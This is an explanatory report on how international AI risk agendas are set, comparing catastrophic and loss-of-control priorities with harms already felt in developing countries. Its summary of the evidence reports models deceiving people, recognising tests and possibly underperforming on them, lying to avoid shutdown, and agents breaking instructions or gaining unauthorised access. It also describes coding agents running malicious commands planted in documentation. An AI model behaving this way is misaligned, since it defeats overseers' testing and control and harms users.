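# Whose risks count in setting international AI risk agendas

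## What an international AI risk agenda is and who has set it so far

An international AI risk agenda is the list of dangers from artificial intelligence that an international body agrees to study, fund work on and regulate. There are several such lists. Governments have written a new one at each of a series of summits since 2023, the United Nations has begun writing one, and smaller groups such as the G7 have their own. Some governments and scientists want to put catastrophes first, such as a biological attack carried out with AI's help or an AI system that people can no longer stop. Others want to start with the harms that fall hardest on poorer countries: lost jobs, data that foreign firms collect and profit from, dependence on foreign technology, and exclusion from AI's benefits. Still others want military AI on the agenda and point out that most of these forums leave it out.

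### The safety session in Geneva

People holding these views met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Dialogue is a UN meeting where all member states, companies, academics and civil society compare how they govern AI. It cannot regulate or enforce anything, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Its scientific counterpart is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. The UN Panel writes a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities and risks outside the military domain and presents it to the Dialogue.

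On the first day, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel, warned the plenary that tests had shown the most advanced models can deceive people, recognise when they are being tested and hide what they can do. He added that nobody has a technical guarantee that AI will follow human instructions or laws. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* transcribes the session.

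The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI followed the next morning. One speaker was the lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, a yearly expert assessment of general-purpose AI with a British secretariat. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*, the lead writer told delegates that they could not dismiss frontier risks as speculative and that keeping increasingly independent AI agents under human control was "an urgent and persistent problem".

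Several delegates from developing countries instead raised inequalities in who sets safety standards and who can test AI systems. Pakistan's delegate asked the room to be clear about "how safety is defined, by whom, and for whose interest", arguing that a small number of states and firms set the standards and that a country that cannot test a system has to take other people's word that it is safe. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister and a co-chair of the session, made a related point about hardware: "Concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence." South Africa's delegate credited the G7, OECD and EU frameworks with setting a useful baseline, but warned that governance could reinforce existing inequalities. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reported a sharper demand from South Africa, for frameworks that reflect the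 realities of developing countries. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a human rights group that works on deepfakes, complained that people who hear the word "safe" think immediately of catastrophic risk, although "the most widely distributed harm is already here".

The speakers disagreed about which risks should come first and who has the standing to decide, but they did not divide into one camp that believes in catastrophe and another that does not. Bengio himself counted "profoundly inequitable access and control" among the consequences that already worry the UN Panel. Pakistan's delegate asked for meaningful human oversight of AI in both civilian and security uses, and Bangladesh's delegate described systems that are too opaque to interpret and open to attack. Orembo, of the think tank Research ICT Africa, calls the fears about frontier models legitimate.

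### The dangers and the countries in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the category changes as the technology advances. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, refers to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm across many countries. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It could cause a catastrophe, as could a terrorist using a capable model that follows instructions.

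Very few countries have much compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Bogantes Zamora told the Geneva session that the United States holds about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 percent. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35, and institutions elsewhere 13.

Orembo's article distinguishes model risk from deployment risk, a distinction that recurs throughout the dispute. Model risk comes from what a model can do, such as deceiving its users or helping someone build a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from how and where people use a system, and from the institutions around it. For example, a lender's scoring system may shut informal workers out of finance, or a welfare office may automate its decisions and offer no appeal. Orembo argues that a model can pass every frontier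 safety test and still do harm in a country whose courts and regulators cannot catch the failure.

The two kinds of risk overlap. When a medical translation tool fails in a language its developers never tested, the fault lies partly in the model and partly in the decision to use it there. A member of the UN Panel told the Geneva session that evaluators should move from testing models alone to testing whole systems, with their tools, users and surroundings. Evaluators who did so would encounter both kinds of risk.

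Developing countries are low- and middle-income states. There are well over a hundred of them, and they do not form a bloc. China is one by this measure, and it is also the world's second AI power. India presents itself as a voice for poorer countries, yet while it hosted the 2026 summit it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply. The alliance is meant to counter Chinese AI efforts, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Kenya takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, while most of Africa does not. Their demands also differ. In Geneva, Bangladesh asked for a framework with binding legal obligations, but a treaty strong enough to satisfy it might well be too intrusive for Brazil, which insisted on each state's right to its own regulatory regime.

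### What a place on the agenda brings

Governments fight over which risks are listed because resources go to those risks, often starting with measurement. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, ministers named help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to escape human oversight as two severe risks from frontier models. In the same statement, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they agreed to work out thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to share test methods and data through their safety institutes.

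The work of measuring AI risks also brought in staff. Leaders at the Seoul summit backed the creation and expansion of safety institutes, and hundreds of experts now contribute to the International AI Safety Report. The leaders' declaration also took note of a soft form of rules, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are a set of promises by AI companies.

Items on the agenda differ most in their funding. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Geneva plenary that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. By then, those needs were on the UN's agenda but did not yet have a budget to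 match.

Measurement matters most of the four because it affects the next round of agenda-setting. When somebody tests for a danger, officials can show a minister numbers rather than anecdotes. Bogantes Zamora argued that countries and companies with the most compute have more influence over "which risks are measured, which benchmarks are accepted". Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, told the session that she had found in her audits of AI systems that the field's gold-standard reference datasets often drew less than 5 percent of their material from the global majority, so apparent progress on the benchmark was partly an illusion. In ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab describes the lack of capacity to oversee AI as one of the least-discussed divides between countries.

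Most of this is testimony from people with a stake in the answer, and none of them measured how far missing data had skewed any government's priorities. It is still plausible that missing data skews priorities, and priorities can also affect what data is collected. A UN Panel member from the Australian research agency CSIRO described a joint exercise in which the safety institutes tested language models with a common method, with each country covering different languages. The evidence began to arrive after the institutes had put languages on their programme.

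### Keeping an issue from being decided

The classic description of this sort of influence is in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), by the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. They argued that a person or group can exercise power by shaping an institution's values and procedures so that only questions harmless to them come up. Many of their colleagues studied power by looking at who prevailed when disputed issues were decided. Bachrach and Baratz agreed that this captures one face of power, but it misses the other, which operates before an issue reaches a vote. Their example was a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then stays silent. He may fear looking disloyal, expect to stand alone, or assume that his colleagues will shelve whatever he proposes. Because no vote takes place, an observer who only counted votes would conclude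 that nobody had used any power.

Agenda-setting power, in this sense, is the power to choose which issues others get to decide. Critics soon pointed out that an issue nobody raises leaves little to observe, and that a researcher who looks for suppressed issues can find them anywhere. AI diplomacy is easier to study than most cases because the declarations are public and the people who feel shut out have complained on the record.

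The Geneva session's organisers set its theme as interoperability, meaning ways to make different national rules work together. Orembo observes that speakers therefore discussed how to connect existing frameworks rather than what safety is. The moderators asked panellists which standards could serve as building blocks and what problems fragmentation causes, while Pakistan's question about who defines safety came from the floor, in a short timed statement. Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance, who moderated the second panel, warned against a model that "simply exports assumptions and risks and priorities from powerful jurisdictions".

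Yet developing countries knew about the interoperability theme. The General Assembly created the Dialogue by consensus, and the United Nations lists promoting interoperability among its purposes. Pakistan's delegate supported interoperability in the same speech, provided it did not bind many countries to rules made by a few. Pakistan was also able to raise its question, but it did not get a procedure for having it answered.

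Visa problems can also affect who gets to speak. A representative of the Centre for Responsible AI, an Indian research centre, told the session that he was there only because his colleague Geetha Raju could not get a visa at such short notice. According to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, one of the recurring priorities at a gathering of civil society groups was greater transparency in how the Dialogue's agenda and inputs take shape.

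### The summits from Bletchley to Geneva

Britain chose the subject of the first summit in advance. It convened the meeting "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the summit's declaration on 1 November 2023. They included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Indonesia and three African states: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

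The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also raised "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic way of describing loss of control. They listed fairness, bias, privacy and human rights as "critically important" issues too, and welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. But the declaration closes with a plan of work for frontier risk, based on shared scientific evidence and national policies, and includes no similar programme for everyday harms.

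The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept the programme and made it more specific. The leaders of ten rich countries and the EU signed the main declaration. Ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a longer statement the next day. China and Brazil had endorsed the Bletchley text but are on neither list of signatories, and no reason appears in the published documents.

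The ministers wrote about models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, and models able "to evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as equal headings. Under inclusivity, they committed to AI education and capacity-building, which is help with the skills, institutions and equipment a country needs to use and govern AI. They wanted proposals on dangerous capabilities and a finished scientific report on advanced AI before the following summit in France, but they set no date for anything under inclusivity.

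In the Seoul text, ministers also listed "deployment contexts" among the things an assessment of frontier models may consider, and acknowledged that test methods need to account for cultural and linguistic diversity. Orembo's complaint is therefore stronger as a criticism of what the institutes later tested than of what governments signed.

The emphasis changed in Paris in February 2025, when signatories to an international declaration pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to a BBC report cited in Ghana News Agency's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025). Sixty national governments signed, including China's and India's, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and Britain broke the consensus by refusing to sign, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to Law Gazette.

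The text's breadth appealed to sixty governments, but neither the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, nor Britain, which started the summit series, signed it. Baroness Twycross, a British minister, later told a fellow peer that the government had agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address the harder questions about national security (Twycross, 2025). The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* instead attributes Britain's refusal partly to a wish to stay in line with Washington and partly to a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Washington gave no formal reason, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

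The United States and Britain returned as signatories in February 2026 with India's New Delhi declaration, which has the longest list of signatories so far. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two international organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. ThePrint (2026) lists the United States, Britain, China and Russia among the signatories.

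The New Delhi declaration's language differed greatly from Bletchley's. The signatories wrote that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (quoted in Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026), and that countries should be able to develop AI as well as adopt it. They addressed safety as "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", which they described as a foundation for trust and economic benefit. The declaration is a set of voluntary principles under seven headings, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, and Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in it. Companies separately made two voluntary pledges.

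Between 2023 and 2026, the agenda's vocabulary shifted towards developing countries' concerns as the number of signatories tripled, but the record does not show that those countries took control of the agenda. Promising to share benefits is different from planning to study and prevent a harm, and the New Delhi summit produced nothing for job loss or dependence on foreign AI that resembles the thresholds and testing programme the Seoul summit had started for biological weapons. Four summits are too few to show why the wording changed, but three factors probably contributed: larger groups usually agree on less, the American government changed after the Seoul summit, and each host had its own interests.

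Switzerland will host the next summit in the series in Geneva in 2027, which will give it the same advantage in shaping the agenda that Britain used at Bletchley. The Global Dialogue is due to reconvene in New York in May 2027, so governments will have two agendas to argue over within a few months.

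## The case for putting catastrophic and loss-of-control risks first

People who want international bodies to put catastrophic AI risks first usually argue that an advanced AI system, or somebody using one, could do very large and irreversible harm, that the harm would cross borders, that no state could prevent it alone, and that clear evidence may arrive only after it is too late to act. They conclude that governments should direct their limited joint effort to this danger before others, even while experts disagree about how likely it is.

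### How the four claims fit together

Catastrophic harm could come from misuse or from loss of control. On misuse, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that advanced systems may let novices do damage in fields such as biotechnology, cybersecurity and finance. Both kinds of harm may be hard to reverse. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it spreads, and it may be impossible to delete an AI system that has copied itself to computers beyond its operators' reach. By contrast, a lender can reconsider a borrower whom its software wrongly turned down.

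International bodies should handle catastrophic AI risks because the harm would cross borders. A national regulator with enough staff can deal with a faulty credit-scoring system, but it cannot keep out a virus that somebody designed abroad with help from a model made in a third country.

The United States has most of the computing power, so it could slow most frontier training alone. It could not bind Chinese developers, though, and neither government could recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The UN Panel pointed out that the developers of such models cannot monitor how people use them or intervene when someone misuses them. So no state can prevent misuse alone, but the two governments together could control most frontier training.

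The case depends most on the claim that evidence may come too late. If clear warnings would arrive years before a catastrophe, a government could reasonably work on harms that already hurt people until the warnings came, and then turn to catastrophe. That plan fails if the warnings may come late or not at all. The UN Panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which officials can either decide now with too little evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that they can no longer intervene. Irreversibility makes the dilemma serious, since a government could wait if it were able to repair its mistakes later.

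This claim is also the easiest to abuse, because anyone can say of any imagined danger that the proof will arrive too late. An international body that accepted the argument in that form would have no way to choose among the dangers. Supporters therefore need a reason to think that this danger in particular would be hard to see coming. Much of the recent evidence concerns that question.

### Evidence that tests may miss the danger

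The UN Panel's report supports Bengio's warning in Geneva that models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested, which the Panel calls evaluation awareness. The report defines deception as systematically misleading people or other AI agents about what a system knows, plans or can do. In laboratory settings, models have lied, cheated and broken their safety instructions to stop people from shutting them down.

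A model that can recognize tests and deliberately underperform on them could hide dangerous capabilities during testing, whether instructed to or on its own, and then perform at full strength after release. Examiners could not tell from a low score alone whether a model was harmless or was dangerous and had recognized the test.

Examiners also face more ordinary difficulties. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. The Panel concluded that without independent assessment, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Strong models also score almost perfectly on a growing number of benchmarks, so examiners cannot use those benchmarks to determine which model is stronger.

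The speed of AI progress is another reason to put these risks first. The Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that trend held, the length would grow roughly 11 to 64 times in the two years a regulator might need to write a rule. AI systems have also improved quickly at cybersecurity. On CyberGym, a benchmark where an AI agent has to reproduce known security flaws in real software, the top score rose from 22.6 percent to 83.1 percent in about a year. Developers have restricted access to their models with the strongest cybersecurity abilities. According to the United Nations report, AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further.

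The Panel also backed Bengio's point that nobody can guarantee AI will follow instructions. It reported growing evidence of cases where AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, already violate their instructions. The lack of a guarantee proves little by itself, because nobody can guarantee that a new drug or aircraft is harmless either. But the Panel observed that the drug and aircraft industries have rigorous independent assessment, which AI lacks. It also found that having a person check the work, at the end or even at every step, does not automatically improve the outcome.

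An agent can also act against its user's wishes without having any aims of its own. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in documentation and code that widely used AI coding agents would read, and the agents ran malicious commands in up to 84 percent of attempts. A thief or a hostile government could exploit that weakness today.

These findings support the claim about late evidence, because they give good reason to doubt that tests would provide a warning. They are weaker support for any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, since a model that lies in a laboratory to avoid a shutdown is still a long way from one that nobody can stop. The Panel called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It pointed to methods for looking inside models, tests in realistic environments and monitoring after release, though each has gaps. Reading a model's written reasoning, for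 example, helps only if the reasoning is honest and people can follow it.

The Panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy, so it did not tell governments to put catastrophe first, and its report also covers deepfakes, child safety, jobs and neglected languages. Its co-chairs were blunter when the United Nations (2026) announced the report. Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as it becomes more capable. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who is the other co-chair, said the risks were too high for societies, for security and for "our species".

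### Why poorer countries might fear it more

In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poorer countries are more exposed to catastrophe than rich ones. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper, and both lead authors have worked at the ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group. Abungu and colleagues use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people, and they expected such systems within five to ten years.

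The paper begins with Myanmar, where less than one percent of the population had internet access in 2011, when the country emerged from decades of isolation, and roughly 44 percent had it by 2020. The internet brought information and new ways to earn a living, but people also used online platforms to spread hate speech, which made ethnic violence worse. The paper predicts that highly capable AI will also arrive as a technology that foreigners built for other conditions, and that its effects will be larger.

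They give six reasons for concern and develop the economic one furthest. Many poorer countries grew by selling cheap labour, first in factories and later in services such as telemarketing and IT support. AI can take over much of the office work, so firms in rich countries may automate it at home instead of sending it abroad. Robots may later let them do the same with factory work. Poorer countries would then lose their main advantage in trade and earn less from exports, while the gains from AI would go to countries with better infrastructure and more skilled workers. With weaker economies, poorer countries would also have less bargaining power and depend more on richer states.

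The other reasons follow a similar pattern, in which AI makes an existing weakness worse:

- Armed conflict, already frequent in parts of Africa, Asia and the Middle East, could become far more destructive.
- Governments could use AI to build repressive regimes that last.
- People could face manipulation on a scale nobody has seen before, in countries where trust in technology is high.
- Cultures that already have little influence in the world could lose more of it.
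- Developers might fail to make the most advanced systems act in line with human values, with results that could include great loss of life or even human extinction.

Only the last of these is about loss of control. If researchers found a reliable way to make AI follow instructions, the other five would remain, and some might get worse, because a dictator would have a more obedient tool. Abungu and colleagues therefore make a broader case than most people who put catastrophe first. They want anyone who cares about poorer countries to try to influence how companies develop the most capable AI, since several of the harms those countries fear would come from it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal about dangerous AI, is similarly broad and lists mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations along with engineered pandemics.

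The economic argument is a forecast, and the early evidence is mixed. The UN Panel reported that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15 percent in relative terms, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Neither country resembles Kenya or Bangladesh, and the Panel noted that economic studies focus heavily on rich countries and formal work.

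The claim that poorer countries are more exposed is better supported. The Panel judged them disproportionately vulnerable to misuse because they are less able to withstand an attack or limit the damage. It also found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards designed around English-speaking users may miss a mobile money fraud carried out in a local language in East Africa.

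### The Finnish and Norwegian call

By September 2026, some governments were asking for an international institution to deal with these dangers. On 21 September, in the week of the UN General Assembly's annual debate, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an appeal to keep frontier AI under human control, published on the Finnish president's website. Its supporters wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but they meant that the evidence no longer came only from laboratories.

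They made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
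- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

The larger demands are worded more softly. Testing is to be mandatory, but states need only "explore" the institution that might verify it. Støre's own position was a little stronger. He said in a Finnish-language press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), that the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them.

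At launch the call had the support of 22 leaders and ministers, from 20 countries and the European Commission.

| Region | Supporters at launch |
|---|---|
| Europe | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain, European Commission |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
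| Asia-Pacific | Australia, Singapore |
| North America | Canada |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None |
| South Asia | None |

More than half of the twenty countries are European, at most five are middle-income (Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye), and none is low-income. The states with the most power over frontier AI were missing too. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. The call remained open to other leaders.

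Governments that did not sign do not necessarily disagree. In *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026), Jahangir and Hendrix report that Pakistan, which was not among the first supporters, took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but its foreign minister added the condition that "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." Stubb and Støre had partly anticipated this worry in their text, which asks governments to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits. The text also demands trusted evaluation in every region, which addresses the complaint about testing that Pakistan's delegate had made in Geneva, but the demand came with no funding.

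### Whether the danger is too speculative

Critics often ask why a government with urgent problems should give priority to something that has never happened. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, put a blunt version of this objection to the General Assembly. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said. Jahangir and Hendrix describe his speech as pushing back against a risk-first approach. Shettima accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed what it could do for health care, farming and schools.

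Supporters can answer that only part of the argument is speculative. Researchers have observed models deceiving people and recognising when they are being tested, and AI systems have broken into real computers. The step from there to a catastrophe is still a forecast. But forecasts are normal in policy, and some harms that critics would put first, such as the loss of offshore jobs to automation, are also partly forecasts. Waiting for a catastrophe before preparing for one also defeats the purpose of preparing.

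This answer succeeds only in part. The possibility that evidence will come late does not make the danger more likely, and a health minister cannot use it to decide how much to give up for protection. That decision depends on how the minister weighs a small or unknown chance of enormous harm against a smaller but certain one, and on what the government is being asked to do. Independent tests and shared incident reports are fairly cheap and would produce the evidence sceptics ask for, so a government can support them while doubting that catastrophe is near. Slowing AI development means giving up more, especially for countries still waiting for its benefits, and needs a stronger case.

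### What states without frontier developers can do

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) wrote *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* to challenge the assumption that a government such as Zambia's, even if it takes these risks seriously, has no use in acting because companies in California and officials in Washington and Beijing make the decisions. They found this assumption throughout the research on catastrophic risk, which dealt almost entirely with the United States, China and Europe. They also found it in hiring. Open Philanthropy, which they call by far the leading funder in the field, had said it preferred candidates for its AI policy posts who specialised in the US, the EU, Britain or China.

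The paper assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. It then identifies four points where countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could make one more or less likely.

Hardware is the most concrete source of influence over AI. A country might build its own supercomputer, or host data centres where foreign firms rent space and train models over the cloud. Its laws would then apply to what happens inside those facilities. But the world outside the United States and China, including Europe and Japan, has only about 10 percent of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so most states will not gain real influence this way, though a few may.

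Human feedback is another source of leverage. To make a model more helpful and less harmful, developers pay people to compare its answers, then train it to give answers like the ones they prefer. Much of this work takes place in poorer countries, whose governments could set conditions on it. Abungu and colleagues say this matters only if the method remains important. According to the UN Panel, developers have since been shifting towards synthetic data and automated feedback, so this leverage has probably weakened.

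Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, has become more important. A developer can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, as a small company might do to adapt it to Swahili or to local farming. The same process can remove safeguards against misuse. When that happens in Nairobi or São Paulo, the original developer cannot intervene, and the local authorities may be the only ones who can. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman have warned that worldwide control of AI can be "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology". The warning is too strong for frontier training, which needs enormous data centres, but it fits open-weight models well.

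The last lever is diplomacy. Developing countries have helped write and apply many international rules, and the authors argue that how these countries frame an issue can change those rules. On patents, for example, developing countries argued that public health matters more than intellectual property. On climate, the idea that a low-carbon transition would hold back growth influenced what governments would agree to.

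These levers offer more to some countries than to others. Singapore, one of the main examples in 2023, is rich, and Abungu and colleagues left it out of their definition of the Global South in the CIGI paper a year later. A poor country with no large data centres and few AI developers has few levers besides diplomacy. Even in diplomacy it is at a disadvantage, because most governments lack the technical staff to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them.

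Developing countries can make up for some of that with their numbers at the UN, where every state has a vote. In September, Kenya and South Africa used their diplomatic weight to ask for testing of models that neither country makes. But states can also use that weight to oppose safety measures. The 2023 paper raises the question of what would happen if developing countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. India, the paper's other main example, was not part of the Finnish and Norwegian call at its launch, and its foreign minister told the General Assembly that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem and develop its own models. If enough developing countries rejected common limits for that reason, they could block a safety treaty.

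## The case for putting harms already felt in developing countries first

People who want international bodies to start with present harms argue that AI systems already hurt people in poorer countries, who have little protection when a system fails, and that the usual safety tests do not cover such failures. They add that national governments cannot solve the problem alone because foreign companies own most of the technology and take much of the profit.

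Anthony, Sharma and Noor (2024) made this case in detail in *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They wrote that the main AI risks in the Global South have less to do with what rich countries call AI safety than with older patterns of extraction, exclusion and marginalisation. Orembo made the case again after the Geneva meeting, calling ordinary deployment risks "existential" for the people they affect because the damage builds up slowly.

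Neither asks governments to ignore frontier models. In *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, LaForge (2024) asks only that the risks that matter to developing countries get "equal weight". These authors don't go as far as putting present harms first, but their evidence is the best support for doing so.

### How a safe model can cause harm

Orembo argues that safety rules assume a "safe background", which includes working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, reliable electricity, formal jobs that leave records, and a press that reports failures. If a company publishes a transparency report about its software where those institutions exist, a journalist may find a problem in it, a regulator may investigate, and a court may order the company to pay. Elsewhere, the same report can lead to no action at all.

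Orembo does not name a specific system in the credit-scoring example, but an invented case shows how one could harm informal workers. A lender licenses scoring software that a foreign company built with bank and payroll records. The lender earns $10 when a borrower repays a $100 loan and loses $100 when a borrower defaults. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the lender breaks even when 10*p* = 100(1 − *p*), or when *p* is about 91 percent. It therefore refuses anyone with a lower score.

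Suppose a market trader applies for a loan. She has repaid every loan from her savings group for ten years, but no bank recorded the payments. The lender's software can only give her the average repayment rate for applicants without records, say 85 percent, and the lender turns her down. The lender also turns down every other applicant without records, although 85 out of every 100 would have repaid. The software may be right about the average, but it has no information that would separate the reliable borrowers from the others.

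Anthony and colleagues argue more generally that financial records describe people with formal assets but miss what other people own, and that anyone who sets an accuracy threshold for credit is deciding which kind of mistake is worse.

The mistake can also last, because a lender that refuses these applicants never learns that most of them would have repaid, and the software company gets no new data to improve the next version. The trader could offer other proof, but only if somebody told her what was missing. If the lender will not explain and the regulator has no staff to investigate, she might try the software company. Anthony and colleagues found that multinationals' regional offices mostly handle sales and operations, while the teams responsible for trustworthy AI usually work at headquarters, often in the United States. Even a sympathetic local employee may therefore have no power to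 help her.

Tests for deception or for help with biological weapons would not detect this problem, and a test of average accuracy might miss it too. The example also weakens one argument for putting catastrophe first, that ordinary harms are easier to reverse, because a lender can reconsider a refusal but in many places nobody can force it to.

### Cases from India, Kenya and Tanzania

The Carnegie paper describes a real system with similar effects, an algorithm that authorities in India used to detect welfare fraud. It removed 1.9 million claimants from the rolls. A later check of 200,000 people found that the algorithm had wrongly removed about 15,000 of them, or 7.5 percent. If that sample was typical, roughly 140,000 people lost support they were entitled to. Some brought documents to prove their eligibility, but frontline officials trusted the algorithm over the documents.

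In Kenya, cattle herders used an American image-recognition tool to spot malnourished animals. Its developers had trained it on Western breeds such as Holstein and Angus, which are heavier than local breeds such as Boran and Sahiwal, so it repeatedly classed healthy Kenyan cattle as underfed. Herders in Kiambu County, who told interviewers they had not known the tool had been trained on different breeds, stopped trusting it.

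Tanzania's government managed to fix a similar problem. It wanted to use AI to help decide which roads to repair, but the existing algorithms had been trained on smooth roads in the United States and Europe, and more than 95 percent of Tanzania's roads are partly paved dirt roads. Officials noticed the problem, worked with scientists to label local images by hand, and trained a new algorithm from scratch. This required local data and people who could tell that the imported algorithms did not work.

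These individual cases do not show how common such failures are, and the failures happen in rich countries too. Anthony and colleagues cite commercial healthcare algorithms in the United States that cut the number of Black patients selected for extra care by more than half. In their view, the victims all lack the power to raise the alarm and get redress. A country's income is only a rough guide to who has that power, since a poor patient in Chicago may have less of it than a rich one in Lagos.

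### When systems fail in a patient's language

The evidence on medical translation is better because researchers can compare a system's output with a correct translation. The UN Panel reported that machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "antibiotics" into "insecticide" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia.

Those examples come from *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025), in which Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues tested Google Translate because earlier research suggested that doctors use it with patients. They translated 500 English sentences into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely used language. Half of the sentences came from World Health Organization documents and half from the notes that a Boston hospital gives patients when they go home. Native speakers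 judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how dangerous any error was, and a doctor who speaks both languages checked their ratings.

In the hospital notes, 46.6 percent of the translations did not adequately convey the meaning, compared with 38.5 percent for the general health information. The Tigrinya translation of a note about antibiotics would have told the patient that the hospital had given them insecticide through a drip and was sending them home with more to swallow. In Amharic, advice to "wean down" a medicine became advice to cut off breasts. The tool also made smaller errors that were dangerous, such as dropping the "non" from "non-weight bearing", which would have told a patient to stand on an injured leg.

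The percentages probably overstate how often Google Translate fails on ordinary medical text. To find a wide range of errors, Nigatu and colleagues included sentences that changed a lot when the tool translated them into the other language and back, and they also selected for medical terms. They tested only sentences, so the study doesn't document harm to patients. The consistency of some errors is more worrying than the overall rate. The tool kept translating "antibiotics" as "insecticide" in Tigrinya, whichever set of documents the sentence came from.

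The researchers also tried two simple repairs. They had a language model simplify the English first, and they translated through Arabic, which is related to both languages. Each method removed some errors but introduced others, and neither corrected the word for antibiotics. Scarce data is part of the reason. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), a survey of research on the language, found that most translation studies had fewer than 20,000 sentence pairs.

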